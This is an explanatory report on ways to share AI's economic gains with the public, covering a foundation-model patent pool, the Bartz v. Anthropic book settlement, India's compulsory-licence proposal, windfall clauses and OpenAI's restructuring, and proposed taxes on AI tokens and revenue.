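In April 2026 a group of companies launched what appears to be the first patent pool for foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, named Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft as founding board members. The other four members were Block, eBay, Figma and TD Bank Group.

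*Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes a worldwide, royalty-free licence among the members. Each member pays $25,000 a year, or less if it is small. At the full price, nine members would together pay $225,000 a year, about what Avanci charges for 7,000 5G cars. The licence covers foundation models and their supporting software, including training software. MLex, a legal news service, reports that it excludes hardware, user applications and versions of a model built for a particular field.

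Giving up royalties costs the members little if they all use one another's patents. If each of the nine owed each of the others $10 million a year, every company would pay and receive $80 million, so cancelling the debts would leave nobody worse off and save the cost of negotiating and suing. The real exchange is presumably less even, because some members own far more AI patents than others. Avanci can collect royalties because car makers need many mobile patents that belong to other companies, whereas SAIL's members both own and use the patents.

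None of this produces a payment to the public. Linda Biel, managing director of the company that runs SAIL, told MLex that the aim is for investment to go into "innovation that benefits the public and not to legal friction". The public may gain if lower legal costs make AI cheaper. But even if SAIL began charging outsiders, a patent pool's royalties would ordinarily go to the patent owners. A public university that joined on the current terms would give up the right to charge other members for its inventions. CSIRO earned its Wi-Fi money by using such a right.

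SAIL also prevents lawsuits only among its members. Google and OpenAI were not among the first nine members, and *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026) reported in late May that SAIL was still looking for members. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk put the members' holdings at more than 20,000 patents, while ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first ever patent licensing group* (2026) puts them at more than 33,000. Neither figure is a count of the patents that a foundation model needs.

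### Could an AI standard create essential patents?

If every AI developer had to follow a common standard, the owners of patents essential to it, known as standard-essential patents (SEPs), could charge them all. Marks & Clerk suggests that something similar might happen without a standard if competitors all come to depend on the same basic technology. CMS points to a more direct route through CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies whose work supports the EU's AI Act and whose intellectual property rules allow for SEPs.

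The standards for the AI Act mostly concern matters such as risk management, record-keeping and testing. A developer can usually handle these in several ways, so a patent on one method would rarely be essential to the standard. The standards are also voluntary. They give a company a convenient way to show that it complies with the Act, but it can choose another, so a patent owner that asked for too much might drive companies away from the standard.

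MPAI, a standards body founded in 2020, is a more likely source of SEPs. Its standards specify how AI components, such as those that process speech or video, exchange data. Before the engineers write a standard, the patent owners agree on the terms of a future licence, except the price. This settles some questions that ETSI leaves to later negotiation. But a company can sell a chatbot without following any MPAI standard, so a patent essential to one gives its owner no claim on the AI industry as a whole.

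AI lacks several features that made 5G patents so valuable. A phone has to work with other manufacturers' network equipment, so its maker cannot replace the required signalling method with a better one of its own. Two AI models, by contrast, can have entirely different designs and still answer the same question in English.

Models do need common ways to connect to other software. Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools such as databases, which is probably the closest thing AI has to Wi-Fi. However, in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new foundation for open AI technology (SiliconANGLE, *Linux Foundation announces Agentic AI Foundation joined by Anthropic, OpenAI, Block*, 2025). Two months later the foundation announced 97 new members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). An outsider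 might still own a patent that the protocol infringes, but the companies promoting it do not seem to plan to rely on royalties for income.

Secrecy is another obstacle. The owner of a 5G patent can compare the patent with a published standard and test a phone bought in a shop. The owner of a patent on a training method may have no evidence that a developer uses it, because training happens on private computers and the developer does not publish the details. A court can order disclosure, but the owner usually needs some grounds for suspicion to bring a case.

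Developers can also replace a patented method when they train their next model, so the patent owner can charge no more than the method saves them compared with the best free alternative.

A government laboratory might still invent something that every AI developer needs, patent it in the right countries and collect payments as CSIRO did. Its claim would cover only the value of that one invention for about 20 years, far less than a share in the gains from AI.

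### Paying authors for pirated books

Authors and publishers have obtained much more from AI companies than any public patent owner has. In the class action *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright owners of books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) made the deal final on 20 July 2026.

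The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement is compensation for piracy. William Alsup, an earlier judge in the case, had ruled that AI companies can train on books they buy legally, but that this does not excuse pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic stated that it had not trained its commercial models on any part of the two pirate libraries.

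The settlement covers 482,460 books. Buying a copy of each for $20 would have cost Anthropic about $9.6 million, less than 1% of what it agreed to pay. A developer that follows Alsup's ruling may therefore owe an author no more than the price of one book, however much its models earn. The ruling is one trial judge's view, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled.

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and its copyright owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. The administrator therefore had a record of each book and a way to look for its owner. It sent notices that reached potential owners of 99.5% of the books, and by April 2026 it had received claims for 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. These rates are high by the standards of collecting societies that distribute copying levies.

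The award is about $3,000 per book before costs. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, from the $187.5 million they had requested, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). If administration costs another $15 million, as estimated, the sum available for the claimed books is roughly

$$\frac{\$1{,}500\text{m} - \$101.56\text{m} - \$15\text{m}}{440{,}490} \approx \$3{,}140$$

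per book. Authors and publishers divide this according to their contracts or, for non-educational books, a default split that they can choose. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said in November that the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest has to wait for Anthropic's last payment into the fund. Meanwhile, two law firms are appealing against their exclusion from the fees, as reported in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

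Owners of unregistered books received nothing from the settlement. Eight Italian publishers and others asked the judge to widen the class or add books to the list, but she refused. Anyone with a book outside the list can still sue separately. The settlement also leaves out people who wrote newspaper articles, forum posts or computer code, because the case was about books.

Some authors objected that the settlement should include a licensing scheme or require Anthropic to credit its sources. The judge said this was beyond the settlement's scope. The authors gave up only claims about Anthropic's copying before 25 August 2025, and kept the right to sue over future conduct and over anything its models produce. The settlement is a single payment for past acts, so an author whose book trains every later model would need a new agreement or a new lawsuit to be paid again.

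### India's proposal for a compulsory licence

In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's industry department proposed a continuing payment instead. Under a compulsory licence, which copyright owners could not refuse, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully. A developer would pay nothing until it sold an AI product, then a fixed percentage of its worldwide gross revenue, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI copyright licensing one nation one license one payment framework* (2025). Like a levy on phones, the charge would not require proof that anyone had copied a particular work.

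A new non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to organisations representing each type of work, such as music or books. A government-run committee would set the percentage and review it every three years. The licence would also apply to past training, according to *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* by the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, part of an Indian law school. The Centre thinks both authors and developers could bring legal challenges, because authors would lose the chance to sue for past infringement and developers would owe money for acts that nobody had told them to pay for at the time.

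Suppose the rate were 1% and a developer had $20 billion in worldwide revenue, $600 million of it from India. The developer would owe $200 million on its worldwide revenue, or $20 per work if the money were divided equally among 10 million registered works. If the charge applied only to Indian revenue, the developer would owe $6 million, or 60 cents per work.

CCIA (2026), whose members include large American technology companies, objects that a charge on worldwide revenue would work like a digital services tax, because it would not depend on how much a developer used Indian works. Its members have an interest in paying less, but using worldwide revenue as the base is a real problem. If 50 countries each charged 1% of the same worldwide revenue, a developer would owe half its revenue. India could argue that a developer that trains a model on Indian writing earns money from that writing everywhere.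 By that reasoning, though, each country's rate should match its authors' share of the training data, and a court or committee would again have to count tokens.

The Indian scheme would reach many more people than the *Bartz* settlement, but owners would have to register their works to be paid, as Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) notes. That would leave out people who write online under false names and those who never hear of the register. Authors who object to AI could not keep their work out of it. *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, adds that the proposal ignores open licences, whose users share work freely on condition that others do the same. Some programmers would presumably rather have others meet that condition than receive $20.

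The Cyril Shroff Centre expects payments to be too small to encourage anyone to create, and doubts that the organisations could verify millions of authorship claims. CCIA warns that the scheme could reward quantity over quality. If every work earned the same $20, for example, someone could use an AI model to write 10,000 short stories and try to register them all. Paying according to a work's value would prevent this, but someone would have to assess that value.

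Another objection was that developers could avoid Indian copyright law by training abroad. The Delhi High Court has since weakened that objection. In July 2026, the court decided that it could hear the news agency ANI's claim against OpenAI even though OpenAI's servers were outside India. OpenAI offers its services to Indian users, and ANI is based in Delhi.

The rest of the decision favoured OpenAI. The court refused an interim injunction because training on ANI's articles appeared to be fair dealing, an exception that allows some uses without permission. It treated training as private use that included research, even though OpenAI is a commercial company. The lawyers Bhalla and Singhal (2026), in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, think this will make it considerably harder for publishers to obtain training licences. The ruling is provisional, and the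 court left the main questions for the trial.

If training turns out to be lawful, a compulsory licence can no longer be justified by claiming that developers infringe copyright. The Indian parliament could still create a duty to pay for a lawful activity. But that charge would look more like a tax paid to authors, and taxpayers might ask why authors should receive all of it.

The proposal has made little visible progress, and authors have received nothing under it. Public comments closed on 6 February 2026, after an extension that CADE reported in *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*. A second paper, on authorship of AI-generated material, was due the same month. By October it had still not appeared and the committee had fallen silent, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

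### Who pays when authors are paid?

Compulsory licensing has supporters outside India. In a study for the European Parliament (2025), the economist Christian Peukert examined how to keep people creating new work once AI can learn from it. He cited evidence that creators produce less after they find out that AI companies are training on their work. PYMNTS, a business news site, quotes him arguing for a compulsory licence with a regulated rate, which would avoid the high cost of getting permission from each owner.

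Voluntary licences may be enough in some markets. The US Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) gives popular music and stock photography as examples, where a developer can license a large amount of valuable material at once. A developer has much less reason to negotiate with someone who wrote 40 restaurant reviews.

Peukert also concluded that AI users would bear most of the cost of copyright royalties, because developers would pass it on in their prices. If a developer charged a billion users an extra $1 a year and paid the $1 billion to five million authors, each author would receive $200 and the other 995 million users would each be $1 poorer. Royalties are therefore a poor way to share the gains from AI with the public, since most of the public would be paying, though they may be a reasonable way to pay for new books and journalism.

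### The argument from common knowledge

A broader claim is that AI draws on everyone's work, so everyone should share in what it earns. The argument has three premises:

1. The public supplied much of what makes AI valuable. People wrote the text that models learn from, paid for research through their taxes, and built up the knowledge behind both.
2. AI companies have not paid most of these people for what they supplied.
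3. People who supply part of what makes a product valuable, and receive no payment for it, are entitled to a share of its earnings.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Language models learned language from text people wrote, and governments funded university research on neural networks for decades before it was profitable. But these facts do not show how much of AI's value the public supplied. Developers have also spent billions on the chips, electricity and engineers needed to turn that text into models.

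In 2000, the economist Herbert Simon compared incomes in rich and poor countries and made a rough estimate that 90% of income in the rich ones came from what he called social capital, which includes stored knowledge. If he was right, a dentist in Denmark, like an AI company, owes most of her income to other people's work. Simon therefore argued for a high tax on everyone's income. To justify a special charge on AI companies, one would also have to argue that they depend unusually heavily on other people's work, or that they threaten the livelihoods of the people who did it.

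The second premise is true of most people who have written something online, but it has exceptions. Anthropic is paying the authors in the *Bartz* settlement, and some publishers have sold licences. Employers had already paid many journalists and scientists for their work, although a reporter's salary in 1995, for example, did not account for its use in language models.

A critic can reply that the public is paid through cheap or free access to AI systems, which for many people may well be worth more than any royalty. But people do not gain in proportion to their losses. A translator might get $300 worth of help a year from a chatbot and lose $20,000 in income because her clients use it too. The reply is also weaker if a few developers dominate the market, because they can keep more of the benefit as profit.

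Critics have most reason to reject the third premise. People generally owe nothing for using what others have discovered. Copyright protects an author's wording but not facts or ideas, and patents expire. An engineer who uses calculus does not pay Newton's heirs, and the world would be much poorer if she had to. On this view, AI companies have used other people's discoveries as every student does, but on a large scale.

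Scale might make a difference, because no student can read millions of books and then compete with all their authors at once. Defenders of the argument can also say that societies adopted free use because it benefits nearly everyone. If the benefits go mainly to a few companies, a legislature has a reason to add a charge. This reply is sensible, but it gives up part of the original argument, because the public's claim then depends on which rule would be best from now on rather than on a debt that AI companies already owe.

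Contributions are also hard to measure. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's answer is to let everyone benefit, which avoids an impossible calculation but weakens the link between contribution and reward. A prolific American blogger has probably supplied more training data than a whole village in Niger where few people are online. If payments followed contributions, the blogger would receive more. Most supporters of benefit-sharing want the opposite, so they need another justification, such as human rights.

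### What public funding adds

Public research funding is a more definite basis for a claim than common knowledge, because governments have records of the research they paid for. But paying for research does not by itself create a right to the profits, as the US government found when it lost its patent case against Gilead. Any patents on neural networks from the 1980s would also have expired long ago, and scientists published much of the important work for anyone to use.

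A government could require companies to share revenue in return for future support. For example, it could let companies train models on a public supercomputer if they agreed to pay 1% of the resulting revenue into a public fund. A company that earned $5 billion a year from such a model would owe $50 million a year, and the government could sue under the contract if the company did not pay. The largest developers could avoid this by using their own computers, so the condition would mostly bind smaller companies. Such conditions would work best on something that developers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a country's health records.

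### Why the argument needs a statute

A court can order payment only to someone with a legal right. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* held copyrights in a list of books that the defendant had downloaded. The public has no comparable proof that it owns common knowledge. The closest general doctrine is unjust enrichment, under which a court can make someone give up a benefit gained unfairly at another person's expense. To succeed, a claimant would have to show what the developer took from her personally and why using it was unfair. A ruling that learning from public information is unfair would also threaten search engines, universities and many novelists.

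Even a successful lawsuit would compensate only people who could prove a loss. Someone who has never published anything could lose her job to AI and still have no claim, although she may have paid for the research through her taxes.

A legislature could impose a charge on AI companies and pay every resident an equal amount. It would not have to establish who contributed what, just as West Germany's legislature did not when it put a levy on tape recorders. It would need a majority, a rate and a definition of who owes the money. The argument from common knowledge can help win that majority even if it would fail in court, because legislators may act on a general sense of fairness, while judges usually need a specific wrong.

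Senator Sanders uses the argument in this way to support his bill for a public stake in the largest American AI companies. But the stake would belong to the American public, while the people whose writing and research went into AI live all over the world. A court that recognised a right based on contribution would struggle to exclude foreigners, but a national legislature can do so easily and has some incentive to, because foreigners cannot vote.

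## Profit-sharing promises made by AI developers

A company can promise to share its profits without waiting for legislation, and it can pay people in countries where it owes no tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract that an AI developer would sign while enormous profits were still unlikely. If the profits arrived, the developer would owe a rising share of them to a distributor, which would spend the money for the benefit of humanity.

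### What a signatory would owe

The size of the payment depends on the firm's yearly profit, before income tax, as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the idea with brackets like those of an income tax:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

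Suppose world output is $110 trillion and a developer earns $2 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $110 billion, 1% on the next $990 billion and 20% on the remaining $900 billion:

$$0.01 \times \$990\text{bn} + 0.20 \times \$900\text{bn} = \$189.9\text{bn}$$

That is about 9.5% of its profit, or roughly $23 for each person in the world.

The result depends heavily on one firm earning most of the money. If four developers each earned $500 billion of the same $2 trillion, they would owe $3.9 billion each, or $15.6 billion in total. Growth in world output also reduces the payment. If AI doubled world output to $220 trillion, a developer earning $2 trillion would no longer reach the 20% bracket and would owe only $17.8 billion.

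When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached even the 1% bracket, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. They wanted small payments to begin early so that a firm would get used to paying and would find it harder to argue later that it had never meant its promise to be binding.

### Would shared winnings slow a race?

A developer that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to release a system before it is safe. If the winner has to give away much of the prize, losing is less bad and a developer gives up less by being cautious. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model this argument mathematically in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

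In the model, each firm chooses how much to spend on safety, and safety slows it down. When the firms know one another's abilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{\lambda e}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here *Δ* is the winner's lead in ability over the next firm, and *e* is how bad a firm considers losing to a rival, on a scale where 1 is as bad as the disaster. The share of the prize that the winner gives away is *τ*, and *d* is how bad a firm considers it for the prize to go to good causes, on the same scale as *e*. Without a windfall clause, *τ* is zero and *λ* is 1.

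With a lead of 0.2, *e* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.2, the results are:

| Share of the prize given away | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 9.5%, as in the $2 trillion example | 27% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 79% or more | 100% |

These inputs are invented, but they suggest that the illustrative brackets are too low to reduce racing much. Under those brackets, a developer would never owe more than half its profit, and in the $2 trillion example it would owe less than a tenth.

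The argument also depends on firms caring about the causes that receive the money. If a firm considers a donation as bad as the disaster, *d* is 1, *λ* stays at 1 and the clause changes nothing. Every serious competitor also has to sign. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once all of them have, so that no firm commits alone. Each firm must also believe that the winner will pay. Under these conditions, Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain from signing, especially when the race is most dangerous.

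Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model of two rivals, but there the winner shares the prize with the loser rather than with charity. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, so fear of it gives neither side a reason to let the other go first. The loser's share has to reach

$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}$$

before the rush to deploy too early disappears. *π* is the chance that the system is safe, *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and *I* is the cost of deploying the system. With a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side $10 trillion, and a deployment cost of $1 trillion, the loser needs a third of the prize.

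A rival country would receive far less under a windfall clause. If the distributor paid everyone in the world equally, a rival with a sixth of the world's people would receive about $32 billion, or 1.6% of the $2 trillion profit in the example.

### Comparison with the FRAND promise

A patent owner that makes a FRAND promise gains customers because its invention becomes part of a standard, but a developer that signs a windfall clause gains mainly goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues think that goodwill could make it easier to recruit researchers and make governments less likely to tax the company heavily or seize it. Union Minière had a similar motive in 1946. It had made so much money mining uranium in the Belgian Congo for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars.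 The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

Any company that builds to a standard can enforce a FRAND promise, but under a windfall clause the natural claimant is the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that some or all individuals might also have a right to challenge how the distributor manages the money, but that right would not let them sue the developer for the money. If the distributor were too friendly with the developer to sue, the public could have no remedy.

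A friendly distributor could also agree to change the terms. A patent owner cannot withdraw its promise to ETSI, but the parties to an ordinary contract can usually amend it by agreement. A windfall clause would therefore need to require an independent party's consent to any change. Otherwise, the developer and distributor could lower the rates shortly before the profits arrived.

The last difference is that a court can hold a patent owner to its FRAND promise by refusing to ban the implementer's products or by setting the royalty itself, but can enforce a windfall clause only by making the developer pay.

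American courts do not ordinarily enforce a promise to make a gift, but they have long favoured promises to charities. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a windfall clause to be binding, particularly if the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the firm's donations.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who stopped work on the project in 2023, is less optimistic about English law. If a developer broke the contract early by selling its technology to a company that had not signed, an English judge would have to estimate what the distributor had lost. Damages might be $1.9 billion if the judge saw a 1% chance of a $190 billion payment, or nothing if the judge considered the payment "remote speculation". Courts can sometimes order a party to perform its contract instead, but not when the contract is a pure gift, or when the order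 would force the developer to break a contract with a buyer that acted in good faith.

The student's proposed remedies include letting a panel of experts estimate the loss and having the developer promise shares instead of cash. English courts consider some shares unique, so they are more willing to order a company to deliver them.

The problem of estimating the loss largely disappears once the developer has earned the profits, because the amount due is then simple arithmetic. But the developer might still refuse to pay. If it owed $189.9 billion, had a 30% chance of winning in court and expected to spend $1 billion on lawyers, refusing would cost it

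$$0.7 \times \$189.9\text{bn} + \$1\text{bn} \approx \$134\text{bn}$$

on average, a saving of about $56 billion. This is the hold-out calculation of a phone maker that owes royalties, with much larger sums.

### Shareholders, affiliates and powerful promisors

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires corporate gifts to be reasonable, so shareholders might object that directors have no right to promise away so much of the company's money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, and would then owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted to 2019 at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of about $649 million, only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave in cash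 in 2015.

They compare this with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He made more than $5.3 billion from them, which would have been absurd pay from a company then worth about $100 million, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a companion to the post on remedies, likewise argues that directors would be unlikely to breach their duties by signing in England.

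This defence weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. If the chance of the windfall were 50% instead of 1%, the same promise would cost about $32 billion. The developers most likely to owe money would therefore find it hardest to justify signing. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and call the project time-sensitive.

A company might also try to move its profits to an affiliate that has not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries together, wherever they earn them. Paying the money out to shareholders first would generally be illegal, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts.

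*The Windfall Clause* is less convincing about a sale of the technology itself. It argues that the sale price would count as profit under the clause, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling the technology for less than it was worth. But a buyer will pay much less before anyone knows whether the technology will succeed. Suppose a developer sells it at a profit of $1 trillion, and the buyer later earns $2 trillion a year from it. The developer would owe $8.9 billion once, but it would have owed $189.9 billion every year if it had kept the technology.

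Profit-sharing promises are hardest to enforce against a developer that has become more powerful than the courts. A company earning several per cent of world output could outspend any opponent and might bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with a wide reach, making the developer pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the developer in court. They admit that these measures cannot remove the risk and that a contract cannot preserve the rule of law. Access to the developer's AI is a particularly fragile safeguard, because a company prepared to defy a court could also cut off that access.

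### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI, which helped fund the windfall report, made a similar promise. It began as a nonprofit and later set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money. The company's first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in. Anything above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI later proposed a new structure. The first version would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 and decided to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the nonprofit's control. It completed the change in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on what they can earn.

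The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, also received shares. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), valued them at about $130 billion and said the foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27% stake was worth around $135 billion, which implies that the foundation held about 26%.

Whether the foundation gained from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors take a total of $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. Ignoring any later change in its stake, the foundation's position would be:

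| Total value of OpenAI's profits | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1 trillion cap is an assumption, but any cap produces the same pattern. The foundation now does better than it did under the cap if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI earns the kind of windfall the cap was meant for.

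The cap was also easier to change than a FRAND promise. The nonprofit due to receive the excess also controlled the company, so OpenAI needed its investors' agreement but not the consent of the people meant to benefit. State attorneys general were the main outside check, because they supervise charities and are usually the only officials who can sue a charity's managers for misusing its assets.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for more than a year and did not object. Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* explains that she examined whether profit would weaken the safety mission, whether the nonprofit would keep control and whether it was being treated fairly. The nonprofit keeps the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a product's release. Within a year, at least two members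 of the nonprofit's board must not also sit on the company's board.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained a signed agreement whose first listed term is OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California (California Attorney General, 2025). This is a sensible request from a state official, but it does nothing for most of the people OpenAI says it intends to benefit.

Critics doubt that the nonprofit has much control over the business. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because no one had ever seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Both attorneys general have said they will keep watching, according to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, and Jennings said her office was willing to go to court. Their involvement probably got the foundation a better deal than OpenAI's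 first plan would have, but it did not preserve the cap. The foundation decides how to spend its money, so no member of the public can demand a payment from it.

### Proposals and smaller pledges

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, which would hold investments on the public's behalf. Norway has such a fund, built on oil income, that holds more than $1 trillion. Economists have reasons to favor one. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that if machines can do nearly all work, most income will go to the owners of computers, robots and other capital, so policies that spread this income widely will do the most to reduce inequality.

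Proposing a fund does not commit a company to paying into it. A binding promise would specify an amount. If OpenAI gave the fund 1% of its shares at a valuation of $500 billion, the fund would receive shares worth $5 billion, or about $15 for each American. A government could also require companies to transfer shares, but that would be closer to a tax than to a promise.

Google made a more specific commitment before it sold shares to the public in 2004. It said it intended to give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits "in some form", and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through in 2005. This was only a modest statement of intention, but it applied to ordinary profits and so did not depend on a windfall. Individual technology entrepreneurs have gone further through the Founders Pledge programme, making a binding commitment to give away part of what they receive when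 they sell their companies.

### Making the promise a condition of public support

A government could ask AI developers for a windfall clause instead of a share of revenue in return for public computing time, government contracts or public data, much as a standards body asks patent holders for a FRAND promise.

Some American cities already have similar agreements with the owners of sports teams. When a city helps pay for a stadium, the contract sometimes gives it a share of the proceeds if the owner later sells the team for a very high price. Owners accept these terms because they get the subsidy even if they never make such a sale.

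A developer would make the same comparison. With the 1% chance of a windfall that O'Keefe and colleagues assume, the promise costs $649 million, so the developer would sign to get a government contract that brought in $1 billion of extra profit, but not one that brought in $200 million. If the chance were 10%, the promise would cost about $6.5 billion and the developer would refuse both contracts. Such a condition would therefore tend to attract companies that are unlikely ever to owe anything.

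A government, like a standards body, has the most power before it hands over the data or computing time. Once a developer has trained a model on a country's health records, cutting off access to them does not remove what the model has learned. The government would need to get the clause signed first and choose a sanction it could still use years later, such as cancelling contracts or claiming shares.

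Offering a government contract in exchange for the developer's promise would also fix some of the legal weaknesses of a voluntary clause. The promise would no longer be a gift, and a government with its own lawyers could enforce it. If every bidder had to accept the same clause, companies that wanted the contract would worry less about losing to a rival that had not signed.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider worldwide distribution one of the main advantages of their clause over a national tax. But a government that bought the promise with taxpayers' money could easily keep the proceeds for its own country, which would remove that advantage.

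## Taxes and levies on AI use, chips and company shares

A tax does not need the developer's consent. As late as May 2026, most American proposals for taxing AI were too vague for anyone to calculate the tax owed. Two bills have since supplied figures. Senator Sanders' bill would take half the shares of large AI companies, and a bill in the House of Representatives would charge developers a few per cent of revenue. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Other proposals would tax data centres' electricity use or AI companies' profits.

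### Tokens and model revenue

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% federal tax on the revenue AI companies earn from people using their models. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he called this a reasonable solution even though it was against his own economic interest. Officials could work out each developer's tax bill from its sales records.

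Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) notes that he did not say which fraction. If a unit is a token, even a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million tokens, ten times the price of a model that costs $10 per million.

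U.S. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a more detailed bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, in August 2026. According to PRIA's summary of the same name, a developer would pay either 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of what it receives for AI services and for certain dealings with related companies, whichever is larger. These rates would rise if unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, exceeded 5%.

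The 2% calculation matters when a developer gives away much of its output. If its models process tokens worth $10 billion but it sells $4 billion worth and provides the rest for free, it owes 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, because that is more than 3% of its revenue, or $120 million. If it sells everything at market value, it owes 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also propose a "token tax" set as a percentage of price. In their example, a developer that charges $1 pays the government 10 cents. Steyer's proposal instead charges by the number of units, whatever their price.

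### What happens when prices fall

As with CSIRO's Wi-Fi royalties, a fixed charge and a percentage charge can start out similar but differ widely once prices fall. For example, if a million tokens cost $10, a levy of 50 cents per million tokens is 5% of the price, and a 3% charge on revenue collects 30 cents. If the price falls to $1, the levy is still 50 cents, which is now 50% of the price, while the revenue charge collects 3 cents.

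For a developer that processes 100 trillion tokens a year, the totals are:

| | $10 per million tokens | $1, same use | $1, ten times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Levy of 50 cents per million | $50 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| 3% of revenue | $30 million | $3 million | $30 million |

The levy protects the government's income when prices fall, but it could raise the price of the service by 50% and prevent some of the growth in use shown in the last column. The revenue charge allows that growth, but use has to rise tenfold to keep the government's income the same.

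Like the copying levy on phones, a fixed levy on AI use raises the price of cheap products by the largest percentage. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens adds 2.5% to the price of a model that costs $20 per million tokens and 500% to the price of one that costs 10 cents. A legislature could limit this effect by charging a percentage of the price, with a minimum and maximum, as the United States did for digital recorders in 1992.

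### What would officials count?

Unlike litres, tokens vary in size because each developer chooses how its models divide text. The same sentence can also take more tokens in one language than in another. If a request takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Burmese, a fixed levy per token charges the Burmese speaker three times as much. A developer could also halve its tax by redesigning its system so that each token holds twice as much text, without changing what customers receive.

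Irwin and colleagues worry more about false reports, because only the developer can see everything its model does. A developer could bill customers for one number of tokens and report a smaller number to the government. Many models also produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, which an outside auditor cannot see. Irwin and colleagues propose three levels of checking:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the developer's reports with its own records.
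2. If that fails, officials charge a standard amount for that type of model, based on average use. Norway has taxed oil companies in a similar way.
3. If that also fails, the developer has to let an independent auditor inspect how the model generates its output.

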